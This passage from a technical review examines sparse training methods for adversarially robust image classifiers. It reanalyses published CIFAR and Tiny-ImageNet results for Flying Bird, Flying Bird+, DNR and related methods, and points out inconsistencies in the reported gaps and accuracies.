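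### Flying Bird+: letting the overfitting set the sparsity

Flying Bird keeps the number of weights constant. Flying Bird+ extends Flying Bird by changing this number based on two measurements from every epoch: the gap between robust accuracy on the training and validation sets, and the robust loss on the validation set. The algorithm keeps a queue of recent values for each measurement, and at every update it computes how often the values in each queue rose from one epoch to the next.

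Suppose the queue holds gaps of 12.0, 12.6, 12.4, 13.1 and 13.9 points. Three of the four changes are increases, or 75%. If this percentage exceeds a preset threshold, the algorithm raises the share of weights it removes. If the validation loss rises frequently, the algorithm raises the share it restores. These adjustments begin only after a set point in training.

The idea is to shrink a network that overfits and enlarge one that has too little capacity. But validation loss also tends to rise when a network overfits, so both signals are likely to appear together late in training. The default settings then favour removal, because the increase is 0.4% for pruning and 0.05% for regrowth.

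It is harder to work out how much the network shrinks. The pseudocode multiplies the pruning share by 1 + 0.4%, so a share of 50% becomes 50.2%. Even if this happened at all 35 updates, with no extra regrowth, sparsity would rise only from 80% to about 80.7%. But Chen and colleagues report that the finished Flying Bird+ network labeled 80% needs half the computation of the Flying Bird network with the same label, and 15% less than the one labeled 90%, so the real increments must be much larger. If 0.4% referred to all the weights in the network, for example, about 25 increments would raise sparsity from 80% to 90%.

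The label "80%" therefore refers only to the starting sparsity of a Flying Bird+ run. Judging by the computation, the finished network is probably at least 90% sparse, though the exact figure depends on which layers lost weights.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues trained both versions on ResNet-18 with the same recipe as the fixed masks. All values except the sparsity labels are test accuracies in percent or gaps in points:

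| Network | Robust, best | Robust, final | Standard, best | Standard, final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 51.10 | 43.61 | 81.15 | 83.38 | 38.82 |
| Flying Bird, 80% | 51.62 | 46.37 | 80.55 | 83.17 | 28.90 |
| Flying Bird+, 80% | 51.70 | 47.51 | 80.74 | 83.16 | 23.89 |
| Flying Bird, 90% | 50.97 | 48.10 | 79.62 | 82.93 | 20.07 |
| Flying Bird+, 90% | 50.88 | 49.27 | 79.95 | 82.65 | 15.16 |

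At the best checkpoint, the sparse networks' robust accuracy is within 0.6 points of the dense network's, slightly higher at 80% sparsity and slightly lower at 90%. At the final checkpoint, it is 2.76 to 5.66 points higher. Between the two checkpoints, robust accuracy falls by 7.49 points in the dense network and by 1.61 to 5.25 points in the sparse ones, so removing and regrowing weights reduces robust overfitting but doesn't eliminate it.

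Flying Bird starts from an IGQ mask, so comparing it with the fixed IGQ mask isolates the effect of rewiring. Rewiring raises the best robust accuracy by 0.50 points at 80% sparsity and by 1.23 at 90%. It hardly changes the final robust accuracy (−0.37 and +0.05 points), and it widens the robust generalization gap by 3.49 and 4.12 points. The wider gap makes sense because regrowth picks the weights that lower the training loss fastest, which helps the network fit its training images. At 80% sparsity, the final checkpoints of SNIP, SynFlow and IGQ all have slightly higher robust accuracy than Flying Bird's, which contradicts Chen and colleagues' claim that Flying Bird has the highest robust accuracy at both the best and final checkpoints.

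At both levels, Flying Bird+ has a gap about five points narrower than Flying Bird's and final robust accuracy a little over one point higher, probably in part because it has fewer weights. If the 80% Flying Bird+ network ends near 90% sparsity, it is fairer to compare it with the 90% Flying Bird network. It has a wider gap than that network (23.89 against 20.07 points) and lower final robust accuracy (47.51% against 48.10%), though its best robust accuracy is 0.73 points higher.

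### How often to rewire

Chen and colleagues also varied the interval between updates for Flying Bird+ on the same dataset and network, with an initial sparsity of 80%. The second column is the number of updates that fit into a run:

| Interval (iterations) | Updates | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 704 | 50.32 | 49.02 | 13.36 |
| 500 | 140 | 50.57 | 48.37 | 18.92 |
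| 1,000 | 70 | 50.99 | 48.34 | 19.85 |
| 2,000 | 35 | 51.19 | 48.39 | 19.17 |
| 5,000 | 14 | 50.39 | 48.49 | 17.95 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 50.08 | 48.02 | 17.64 |

They chose an interval of 2,000 iterations, which gives the highest peak accuracy, but an interval of 100 gives the highest final accuracy and by far the narrowest gap.

The peak may fall in the middle because frequent updates remove new weights before they have grown, while rare ones leave too few chances to correct the mask. But the test cannot confirm this, because every update also lets Flying Bird+ raise its pruning share. A run with 704 updates may have ended with a far sparser network than one with 35, and this alone could explain its narrow gap. Repeating the test with plain Flying Bird, which holds sparsity constant, would separate the effect of update frequency from that of sparsity.

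### One setup, three different gaps

The row for 2,000 iterations should repeat the 80% Flying Bird+ result from the main comparison, and it doesn't. A third table, from a test of different initial layer densities, contains what Chen and colleagues describe as the same setup once more, with yet another gap:

| Table | Stated sparsity | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 80% | 51.70 | 47.51 | 23.89 |
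| Update intervals, 2,000 iterations | 80% | 51.19 | 48.39 | 19.17 |
| Initial densities, IGQ | 80% | 50.88 | 49.27 | 15.16 |
| Main comparison | 90% | 50.88 | 49.27 | 15.16 |

The third row is identical to the fourth, and the standard accuracies match too, so the test of initial densities almost certainly used 90% sparsity and was captioned incorrectly. All three gaps appear in the preprint.

The second row matches neither result in the main comparison. It may come from another run of the same setup, since two runs of Flying Bird+ can follow different sparsity paths when their gaps develop differently, or the caption may misstate the initial sparsity. The interval table's two robust accuracies for 10,000 iterations, 50.08% and 48.02%, are also identical to those of the fixed SynFlow mask at 90% sparsity, although the standard accuracies and gaps differ. This could be chance or a copying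 error.

Flying Bird+ substantially narrows the dense network's gap on any of these figures, by 14.93 points on the first and 19.65 on the second. Finer comparisons are less reliable, because two supposedly identical setups differ by 0.51 points in best robust accuracy and 0.88 in final robust accuracy, which is as large as many of the differences between update intervals. The 0.20-point lead of 2,000 iterations over 1,000 is therefore very weak evidence that the longer interval is better.

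### Sampling the connections

Two research groups had rewired networks during adversarial training before Chen and colleagues did, aiming for robust networks small enough for limited hardware. Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021), in *Training Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Bayesian Connectivity Sampling*, argued that no effective method yet existed for keeping robust networks sparse throughout training, since the successful pruning methods began with a dense network.

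Their algorithm builds on Deep Rewiring, a 2018 method that *Rigging the Lottery* describes as combining gradient descent with a random walk. Every possible connection receives a fixed sign s, either +1 or −1, at the start, and training changes only its magnitude θ. As long as θ is positive, the weight is s · θ. When an update would push θ below zero, which would flip the weight's sign, the algorithm removes the connection and activates another at random.

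Suppose a connection has the sign −1 and the magnitude 0.03, so its weight is −0.03. An update that lowers the magnitude by 0.05 would make the weight +0.02. A connection can't change sign, so training removes it and activates a dormant one instead. The total number of connections stays the same, but the number in each layer may change.

Özdenizci and Legenstein put this into a Bayesian framework. They treat the mask and the weights as random quantities and draw samples from their posterior, the distribution that combines a prior preference for sparse connectivity with the fit to the data. The sampling technique is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which in its general form updates the magnitudes as follows:

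$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p(\theta)+\nabla_\theta\log p(D\mid\theta)\big]+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi$$

The first gradient comes from the sparsity prior. The second comes from the data D, and Özdenizci and Legenstein use the adversarial training objective for it. The last term is noise that keeps the search moving, with ξ drawn afresh from a normal distribution at each step. Unlike Flying Bird, the method needs no update schedule, because a connection can drop out at any step. It also does not try to predict which new connections will be useful.

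Özdenizci and Legenstein compared their networks with two kinds of static network on CIFAR-10. One had random connections, and the other had the same number of connections in each layer as their own method had arrived at. From the second control, they concluded that good layer densities are not enough and that sparse adversarial training from scratch works because the connections are rearranged. But several of Chen and colleagues' fixed masks come within about two points of the dense network's best robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, so rewiring isn't always necessary. It may matter more at higher sparsity, and Özdenizci and Legenstein tested networks that kept as little as 1% of their weights.

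They also reported higher accuracy than methods that prune a dense, adversarially trained network. One such method is HYDRA, which learns an importance score for every weight under attack and keeps the highest-scoring weights. The advantage held for several adversarial objectives, including TRADES. At 99% sparsity, they also tested VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a wide residual network on the house numbers of SVHN, using attacks that can only query the network and see its answers. Such tests help rule out the possibility that the defence merely hides its gradients from the attacker. The aim throughout was robust test accuracy, which Chen and colleagues cite as the main difference from their own study of the generalization gap.

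### Dynamic network rewiring

Kundu, Nazemi and colleagues (2020) proposed a method closer to Flying Bird, called dynamic network rewiring (DNR), in *A Tunable Robust Pruning Framework Through Dynamic Network Rewiring of DNNs*. DNR also starts from a sparse mask and removes the smallest weights, but it updates the mask after every epoch. The share pruned at each update starts at 50% and falls linearly to zero.

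DNR differs mainly in how it regrows weights. It uses momentum, a running average of recent gradients, to decide how many new weights each layer gets and which ones to add. If an update removes 100 weights and three layers account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the momentum, they receive 50, 30 and 20 new weights. Layers whose weights still need large changes therefore become denser, and the user only has to set the sparsity of the whole network.

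Averaging gradients over many batches reduces noise. But Lei and colleagues found that successive gradients resemble each other less in sparse networks, which limits this benefit because the older gradients in the average are less informative. Nobody has compared the two regrowth rules under the same adversarial training recipe.

DNR trains on clean and attacked images together, with the loss

$$J_{\text{tot}}=\beta\Big[J(x)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{l}\big\|\theta_l\odot m_l-z_l\big\|_2^2\Big]+(1-\beta)\,J(\hat x)$$

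J(x) is the loss on clean images and J(x̂) is the loss on attacked ones. Kundu and colleagues weighted them equally by setting β to 0.5. In the sum over layers l, θ is the weights, m is the mask and z is a copy of the masked weights from the start of the epoch. The sum penalizes changes to the weights relative to this copy. The first five epochs use only clean images.

On CIFAR-10, with about 95% of the weights removed, DNR reached the following test accuracies. ADMM here is an earlier method that alternates between training and pruning, and needs a sparsity level for each layer in advance:

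| Method, network | Compression | Clean (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 16.8× | 86.34 | 40.62 |
| ADMM with near-uniform layers, VGG-16 | 19.7× | 83.87 | 32.87 |
| DNR, VGG-16 | 20.9× | 86.74 | 43.21 |
| DNR, ResNet-18 | 21.6× | 87.32 | 47.35 |

ADMM's robust accuracy falls by nearly eight points when all layers but the first have the same sparsity, though the network is also somewhat smaller. This strongly supports letting the algorithm find the layer densities. On Tiny-ImageNet, a VGG-16 compressed 20.6 times had 14.46% accuracy under PGD, about the same as the unpruned network's 13.87%.

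The source of DNR's lead over ADMM is less clear. When Kundu and colleagues left out the penalty on weight changes, the robust accuracy of VGG-16 fell to 40.62%, the same as ADMM's. Rewiring alone therefore matched ADMM's accuracy at greater compression, and the penalty added the other 2.59 points. For ResNet-18, the penalty added 2.02 points. These gains are surprisingly large for such a weak penalty. With ρ at 0.0001, it pulls on a weight that has moved by 0.1 only a tenth as hard as ordinary weight decay pulls on a weight of size 0.1. Repeated runs would show whether the gains are real.

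Kundu and colleagues' accuracies are of little use for judging robust overfitting because they come from the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on clean test images. Clean accuracy can keep rising during robust overfitting, so the chosen network may already have lost some robustness. It would also be misleading to compare DNR directly with Flying Bird's published figures, because Kundu and colleagues' attack had only seven steps, compared with Chen and colleagues' 20, and half their training loss came from clean images.

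DNR can also remove whole channels of a convolutional layer, which speeds up computation on ordinary hardware more than scattered zeros do. But Kundu and colleagues found that removing individual weights allowed about ten times as much compression as removing channels before accuracy suffered.

### Sparse spiking networks

Özdenizci and Legenstein returned to sparse robust networks with Schmolli and Baronig in *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025). Neurons in a spiking network accumulate input over time and send a binary pulse when the total crosses a threshold. Because the pulses are binary, the network can replace many multiplications with additions, which can save energy on suitable hardware.

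The study takes the opposite route from connectivity sampling, starting with a dense conventional network and ending with a fixed mask. Schmolli and colleagues first train the dense network adversarially for 100 epochs. They prune it with HYDRA or with HARP, a related method that also learns how many weights each layer should keep, and train the pruned network further. They then copy its weights into a spiking network and calibrate the firing thresholds on training images. Finally, they adjust the weights and thresholds with another round of adversarial training, keeping the mask fixed.

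They chose this route because their first attempts to train very sparse spiking networks adversarially from scratch had failed. The comparison networks they trained from scratch had fixed connections, either random or taken from the pruned conventional network, so the experiments don't show whether rewiring would have helped, as it had in conventional networks.

The converted networks store up to 100 times fewer weights than dense spiking networks, with an estimated 8.6-fold gain in energy efficiency. Schmolli and colleagues trained with a perturbation bound of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. Wei and colleagues found that robust overfitting is mild at that bound, so this setting would be a poor test of whether sparsity prevents it.

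## What shrinks when the gap shrinks, and which kind of mask does better

The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images, so it can narrow because the network does better on test images or because it does worse on training images. Only the first makes a deployed classifier safer. For example, a network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has almost no gap, because its accuracy is about 10% on both training and test images under any attack.

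In their tables, Chen and colleagues list each network's robust generalization gap and robust test accuracy, but not its robust training accuracy. The training accuracy is the sum of the two listed numbers, provided that both come from the same checkpoint.

### Which checkpoint the gap describes

Chen and colleagues don't state whether they measured the gap at the best or the final checkpoint, but their results for one network show that it was the final one. The dense WideResNet-34-10, which has 34 layers, most of them ten times the usual width, has a gap of 52.60 points on CIFAR-10. Its robust test accuracy is 54.73% at the best checkpoint and 46.83% at the final one. Adding the gap to the final accuracy gives a training accuracy of 99.43%, which is plausible for such a large network. Adding it to the best accuracy gives 107.33%, which is impossible, so the gap also can't be the final training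 accuracy minus the best test accuracy.

For ResNet-18 both sums stay below 100%, so the proof doesn't cover it directly. But Chen and colleagues state that all their tables follow the same conventions, and an independent experiment also supports the final-checkpoint reading. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, trained a close relative of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same recipe. After 200 epochs, its robust accuracy was 84% on the training set and 43% on the test set. Around epoch 100, close to its best checkpoint, robust training accuracy was only about 60%. The final-checkpoint reading gives the dense baseline a robust training accuracy of 82.43%, close to that 84%, while the best-checkpoint reading gives almost 90%, about 30 points more than Wu, Xia and Wang measured near their best checkpoint.

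### The split on CIFAR-10

The narrowing of the gap is the sum of two changes, where A stands for robust accuracy at the final checkpoint:

$$G_{\text{dense}}-G_{\text{sparse}}=\underbrace{\big(A^{\text{train}}_{\text{dense}}-A^{\text{train}}_{\text{sparse}}\big)}_{\text{training accuracy lost}}+\underbrace{\big(A^{\text{test}}_{\text{sparse}}-A^{\text{test}}_{\text{dense}}\big)}_{\text{test accuracy gained}}$$

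Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity has a final robust test accuracy of 49.27% and a gap of 15.16 points, so its robust training accuracy is 64.43%. The dense network's robust accuracy is 43.61% on the test set and 82.43% on the training set. The sparse network's gap is therefore 23.66 points smaller. About three quarters of that reduction (18.00 points) comes from lower training accuracy, and the rest (5.66 points) comes from higher test accuracy. Compared with the dense network, the sparse network correctly classifies under attack 566 more of the 10,000 test images and about 8,100 fewer of the 45,000 training images.

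The next table gives the same split for other ResNet-18 networks. Chen and colleagues don't report the training accuracies or either change, so these were calculated from their tables. "Small dense" is a narrower network with no mask and as many weights as the 90% sparse networks.

| Network | Training (%) | Test (%) | Training lost | Test gained | Gap narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 82.43 | 43.61 | – | – | – |
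| Random pruning, 80% | 69.67 | 43.97 | 12.76 | 0.36 | 13.12 |
| Robust Bird, 80% | 69.47 | 46.10 | 12.96 | 2.49 | 15.45 |
| Flying Bird, 80% | 75.27 | 46.37 | 7.16 | 2.76 | 9.92 |
| Small dense | 59.34 | 45.48 | 23.09 | 1.87 | 24.96 |
| Robust Bird, 90% | 63.18 | 46.56 | 19.25 | 2.95 | 22.20 |
| Flying Bird, 90% | 68.17 | 48.10 | 14.26 | 4.49 | 18.75 |
| Flying Bird+, 90% | 64.43 | 49.27 | 18.00 | 5.66 | 23.66 |

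In every row, the gap narrows mostly because training accuracy falls. That isn't harmful in itself, since a classifier is meant for new images, and much of the dense network's 82% probably comes from memorising. But lower training accuracy doesn't guarantee better test accuracy. Random pruning and Robust Bird at 80% sparsity fit the training set almost equally well under attack, yet Robust Bird is 2.13 points better on the test set. The small dense network loses the most training accuracy in the table but gains less on the test set than any Robust Bird or Flying Bird network. Fitting the training images less closely may be necessary for the gain, but how much a network gains also depends on which weights it keeps.

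Flying Bird at 80% sparsity reduces the gap the least but gains more test accuracy than Robust Bird at the same sparsity. Its gap stays wide because it still fits the training images well.

### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

The abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper gives a much larger reduction, 34.44%, for CIFAR-100. That figure is in percentage points and comes from Flying Bird+ on ResNet-18, starting from 80% sparsity, where the gap falls from 54.56 to 20.12, or by 63%. Lost training accuracy accounts for 30.69 of the 34.44 points, nearly nine tenths of the reduction, and gained test accuracy accounts for the other 3.75.

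| Dataset | Network | Training (%) | Test (%) | Training lost | Test gained | Gap narrows by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Dense | 74.18 | 19.62 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Robust Bird | 46.28 | 20.82 | 27.90 | 1.20 | 29.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Flying Bird | 49.46 | 22.00 | 24.72 | 2.38 | 27.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | Flying Bird+ | 43.49 | 23.37 | 30.69 | 3.75 | 34.44 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Dense | 52.60 | 15.76 | – | – | – |
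| Tiny-ImageNet | Robust Bird | 31.67 | 16.45 | 20.93 | 0.69 | 21.62 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Flying Bird | 33.93 | 19.00 | 18.67 | 3.24 | 21.91 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Flying Bird+ | 32.35 | 19.11 | 20.25 | 3.35 | 23.60 |

All of these networks have a nominal sparsity of 80%. Their gains in test accuracy are not trivial for such hard tasks, and on CIFAR-100 the 3.75-point gain is almost a fifth of the dense network's final robust accuracy. The gap shrinks much more than on CIFAR-10 because the dense network has a lot of training accuracy to lose, not because accuracy on new images improves more. It fits the CIFAR-100 training set about as well as a sparse network fits CIFAR-10, but its test accuracy is very low. For Robust Bird on Tiny-ImageNet, higher test accuracy accounts for only 0.69 points of the 21.62-point reduction in the gap, too little to count as a clear gain in a single run.

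Plain Flying Bird on CIFAR-100 also shows how the two parts change with sparsity:

| Sparsity | Training lost | Test gained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.72 | 0.18 | 48.66 |
| 60% | 11.45 | 0.98 | 42.13 |
| 80% | 24.72 | 2.38 | 27.46 |
| 90% | 33.88 | 3.95 | 16.73 |

At 40% sparsity, the gap narrows by 5.90 points, almost entirely because training accuracy falls, while test accuracy barely changes. The drop in training accuracy and the gain in test accuracy both grow as sparsity increases, but even at 90% sparsity the network loses more than eight points of training accuracy for each point of test accuracy it gains.

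Chen and colleagues overstate the reductions in one passage, writing that sparsity shrinks gaps of 28.00 to 63.18 points "to" 4.43 to 34.44 points. The second range is the amount by which the gaps shrink, and the remaining gaps run from 13.24 to 48.19 points. They make a similar mistake about robust overfitting, which they say Robust Bird mitigates by 2.53 to 4.08 points on CIFAR-10. Those figures are how much robust accuracy still falls. It falls by 7.49 points in the dense network, so the improvement is 3.41 points at 80% sparsity and 4.96 at 90%.

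### Static and dynamic masks at equal sparsity

To compare a fixed mask with an evolving one, both networks must have the same number of weights. That excludes Flying Bird+, which ends training sparser than its label. Flying Bird and Robust Bird both keep to their stated sparsity. These are their results on ResNet-18, with RB for Robust Bird and FB for Flying Bird:

| Dataset, sparsity | Best, RB | Best, FB | Final, RB | Final, FB | Gap, RB | Gap, FB |
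|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 80% | 50.18 | 51.62 | 46.10 | 46.37 | 23.37 | 28.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 49.09 | 50.97 | 46.56 | 48.10 | 16.62 | 20.07 |
| CIFAR-10, 95% | 47.53 | 49.62 | 46.48 | 48.46 | 9.20 | 13.32 |
| CIFAR-100, 80% | 25.54 | 26.64 | 20.82 | 22.00 | 25.46 | 27.46 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 24.65 | 26.14 | 22.96 | 23.57 | 16.14 | 16.73 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 80% | 19.58 | 20.34 | 16.45 | 19.00 | 15.22 | 14.93 |

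Flying Bird has higher robust test accuracy than Robust Bird in every row, by 0.76 to 2.09 points at the best checkpoint and by 0.27 to 2.55 at the final one. Neither method has the narrower robust generalization gap in every row. Robust Bird's gap is clearly narrower on CIFAR-10 and at 80% sparsity on CIFAR-100, and the two methods' gaps are nearly equal in the other two rows.

The recovered training accuracies explain this. Flying Bird is more accurate than Robust Bird on both the training and test images, so its gap is wider when its training lead exceeds its test lead. On CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity, it leads by 5.80 points in training and 0.27 in testing, so its gap is 5.53 points wider. On Tiny-ImageNet, it leads by 2.26 points in training and 2.55 in testing, so its gap is slightly narrower. Ranking the two methods by gap on CIFAR-10 would penalise Flying Bird for fitting its training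 set better.

Flying Bird usually has higher standard accuracy too. At 80% sparsity, its best checkpoint beats Robust Bird's by 2.09 points on CIFAR-10, 4.78 on CIFAR-100 and 2.25 on Tiny-ImageNet. But at 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10, Robust Bird leads by 0.21 points.

Four more comparisons use VGG-16, at 80% and 90% sparsity on each CIFAR dataset. Across all ten comparisons, Flying Bird has higher robust accuracy than Robust Bird in nine at the best checkpoint and nine at the final one. Both exceptions are on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16. This consistency is better evidence than any single margin, because the margins are uncertain. Chen and colleagues report another result for Robust Bird on CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, in their test of mask sources. Against that result, Flying Bird has smaller leads, of 0.31 and 0.17 points, and the narrower gap.

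Beating Robust Bird doesn't show that evolving masks are better than fixed ones in general, since several other fixed masks also beat Robust Bird. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, three masks chosen before any training compare with Flying Bird as follows:

| Mask | Best, 80% | Final, 80% | Gap, 80% | Best, 90% | Final, 90% | Gap, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 26.61 | 23.55 | 23.69 | 26.10 | 24.46 | 11.54 |
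| SynFlow | 26.31 | 23.52 | 20.29 | 25.45 | 24.62 | 10.38 |
| IGQ | 26.87 | 23.07 | 27.04 | 26.22 | 24.87 | 13.90 |
| Flying Bird | 26.64 | 22.00 | 27.46 | 26.14 | 23.57 | 16.73 |

At the best checkpoint, Flying Bird, SNIP and IGQ are practically equal. At the final checkpoint, all three fixed masks are ahead of Flying Bird by 0.89 to 1.55 points. The comparison with IGQ is the most informative because Flying Bird starts from the IGQ mask. On CIFAR-100, rewiring that mask lowers robust accuracy at the final checkpoint by 1.07 points at 80% sparsity and 1.30 at 90%, and does not improve it at the best checkpoint.

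Dynamic sparsity does better on CIFAR-10, where Flying Bird's best checkpoint beats SynFlow, the strongest fixed mask by this measure, by 0.45 points at 80% sparsity, 0.89 at 90% and 0.69 at 95%. Flying Bird leads at all three sparsities, but by no more than the differences between supposedly identical runs elsewhere in the study. It is therefore the better of Chen and colleagues' two methods at equal sparsity, but its advantage over a good fixed mask is small on CIFAR-10 and absent on CIFAR-100. Repeated runs of Flying Bird and the fixed IGQ mask on both datasets would show whether rewiring is worth the extra effort.

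### Which measure should decide

Robust test accuracy at a checkpoint chosen with validation images matters most to a user, because that is the checkpoint they would deploy. Standard accuracy should be reported with it, since most images a classifier receives are unmodified. Robust test accuracy at the final checkpoint has a narrower use, which is to judge how much the network is harmed when training isn't stopped in time.

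The drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the final one is a poor substitute for the accuracies themselves. On CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity, the drop is 4.08 points for Robust Bird and 5.25 for Flying Bird. Flying Bird drops further because it starts from a higher peak, and it is still more accurate at the final checkpoint. The abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper also cites a 4.02-point reduction in robust overfitting on CIFAR-100. Of this, 3.75 points come from higher robust accuracy at the final checkpoint and 0.27 from slightly lower accuracy at the best one.

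The gap is an even less reliable guide. Robust Bird on VGG-16 at 80% sparsity narrows the CIFAR-10 gap by 4.43 points, but final robust test accuracy also drops from 42.73% to 41.66%, so the gap narrows only because robust training accuracy falls more. Chen and colleagues allow for this by excluding the small dense network and random pruning for their poor robustness before ranking Flying Bird+ among the networks with the narrowest gaps.

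Early stopping removes no weights, yet it also narrows the gap. Wu, Xia and Wang compared several training methods and found that early stopping had the smallest gap but not the highest robust test accuracy, because its robust training accuracy was also low. If the dense baseline of Chen and colleagues also had a robust training accuracy of about 60% at its best checkpoint, its gap there was only about nine points. Keeping that checkpoint would narrow the gap by about 30 points, which is more than Flying Bird+ does at 90% sparsity, and would also give higher robust test accuracy than Flying Bird+.

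Rice and colleagues had the same difficulty with other remedies for overfitting. With weak weight penalties, robust accuracy still fell late in training, and strong ones stopped the network from learning enough. At the best setting for each method, final robust accuracy was 44.8% with an ℓ2 penalty, 51.2% with cutout (which blanks out a patch of each training image), and 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images). A checkpoint chosen on validation images reached 53.1% without any of these methods.

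The gap still helps identify what limits a network. The dense network has 82% robust accuracy in training and 44% in testing, so it can fit attacked images but generalizes poorly to new ones. At 95% sparsity, Robust Bird has about 56% in training and 46% in testing. Closing its 9.20-point gap entirely would not raise test accuracy above 56% unless the network also fit its training images better.

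## Why sparse networks overfit less: capacity, layer densities and flat minima

Sparse networks have narrower gaps mainly because they fit their training images less closely under attack. Capacity is one reason, since a network with fewer weights can memorise less. It can't be the whole explanation, because networks with equal numbers of weights differ in robust test accuracy by several points. Much of that difference depends on how a mask spreads its weights over the layers. Chen and colleagues also credit the shape of the loss surface, but the evidence for that is weaker.

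### Capacity

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of capacity with their small dense network, which is meant to have as many weights as the sparse ones. The table compares it with the sparse ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, leaving out Flying Bird+ because its final sparsity is unknown:

| Sparsity | Gap, small dense | Gap, sparse networks | Best robust, small dense | Best robust, sparse networks |
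|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 21.68 | 23.37 to 28.90 | 49.04 | 49.32 to 51.62 |
| 90% | 13.86 | 14.68 to 20.07 | 46.81 | 47.09 to 50.97 |
| 95% | 7.87 | 7.96 to 13.32 | 45.99 | 45.64 to 49.62 |

The small dense network has the narrowest gap in every row, so reducing the number of weights is enough to narrow the gap, even without a mask. But at the 90% level, its best robust accuracy is 4.29 points below the full dense network's and 4.16 below Flying Bird's.

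At 80% sparsity on CIFAR-100, SynFlow and the small dense network have almost the same robust training accuracy at the final checkpoint, 43.81% and 43.76%. Yet SynFlow's robust test accuracy is 1.69 points higher, so its robust generalization gap is narrower by about as much. A looser fit to the training set therefore doesn't explain SynFlow's better generalization in this pair.

The number of weights is also an imperfect measure of capacity. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, robust training accuracy is 59.34% for the small dense network, 62.70% for SynFlow and 68.17% for Flying Bird. Width may partly explain the small dense network's lower accuracy. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the square of its width, so a dense network with a tenth of the weights has only about a third as many channels per layer, roughly 20 instead of 64 in the first layers. A masked network can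 keep all 64 channels, with fewer inputs to each. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks reach higher peak robust accuracy, and a mask may preserve some of that benefit.

The small dense network may be an unfair control. Narrowing every layer of a ResNet-18 equally to leave a tenth of the weights would also leave about 10% of the computation, but this network uses only 3.1%. Either it has fewer weights than intended, or it lost most of its channels in the early layers, where each weight is used in the most operations. In both cases, the comparison could exaggerate how much accuracy a network loses by being small and dense.

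### Layer densities

Two masks with the same overall sparsity can keep very different shares of each layer. Suppose a network has three layers and 100,000 weights, and two masks each keep 10,000 of them:

| Layer | Weights | Kept by a uniform mask | Kept by an uneven mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 800 (80%) |
| 2 | 9,000 | 900 (10%) | 4,500 (50%) |
| 3 | 90,000 | 9,000 (10%) | 4,700 (5.2%) |

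Uniform density can damage small layers. The first layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR images has 64 filters, each with 27 weights (a 3×3 patch in three colours). If pruning removes each weight with a probability of 95%, a filter loses all 27 with a probability of 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. On average, about 16 of the 64 filters then receive no input. At 90% sparsity, the average is about four. Filters in the last layers have 4,608 weights each, so they practically never lose all of them.

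IGQ and random pruning differ only in their layer densities. IGQ's best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is higher by 1.80 points at 80% sparsity, 2.65 at 90% and 3.18 at 95%. This widening gap fits the idea that uniform pruning leaves small layers with too few weights. SynFlow scores every weight individually, yet it leads IGQ by only 0.05, 0.34 and 0.11 points at the same sparsity levels.

Randomly choosing which weights to keep within each layer probably works so well because a layer's weights are drawn from the same distribution at initialization. This makes them largely interchangeable at that point, and training can adapt whichever ones remain. Under a fixed mask, however, training cannot move weights from a layer that has too many to one that has too few.

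A pruned network's computation roughly indicates where its remaining weights are, because a convolutional network applies each early weight at more positions in the image than each later one. At 90% sparsity, random pruning leaves 10% of the dense network's computation, as a uniform mask should. IGQ leaves 18%, and SNIP and SynFlow leave 20%, so all three must keep more of their early-layer weights than random pruning does. They also have the three highest robust accuracies among the static masks at both checkpoints. This is consistent with a benefit from dense early layers, although the additional computation might itself help.

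Wang and colleagues provide a similar test on networks that they had already trained adversarially. They removed the smallest 90% of the weights, either separately in each layer or across the whole network, and then continued adversarial training. Both rules keep the largest weights within a layer, so the masks differ only in their layer densities. DenseNet, in the table below, is an architecture in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier layers directly:

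| Dataset, network | Standard, per layer | Standard, global | Robust, per layer | Robust, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.09 | 83.89 | 46.76 | 47.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 72.10 | 79.83 | 41.98 | 44.36 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-BC | 63.15 | 65.19 | 36.68 | 36.85 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 40.32 | 42.21 | 16.11 | 17.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 45.72 | 46.99 | 18.75 | 18.65 |

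Global pruning gives higher standard accuracy in all five rows and higher robust accuracy in four, but only two of the gains in robust accuracy exceed half a point. Layer densities therefore matter for trained weights too, though their effect on robustness varies with the network.

Dynamic masks also depend on the densities they start with. Chen and colleagues started Flying Bird+ from six sets of layer densities on CIFAR-10, probably at 90% sparsity despite the caption's 80%. ERK, which RigL also uses, is a formula that makes larger layers sparser:

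| Source of the initial densities | Robust, best | Robust, final | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 49.09 | 46.96 | 15.61 |
| ERK | 50.57 | 47.70 | 18.64 |
| SNIP | 51.30 | 49.17 | 15.15 |
| GraSP | 50.76 | 47.88 | 18.54 |
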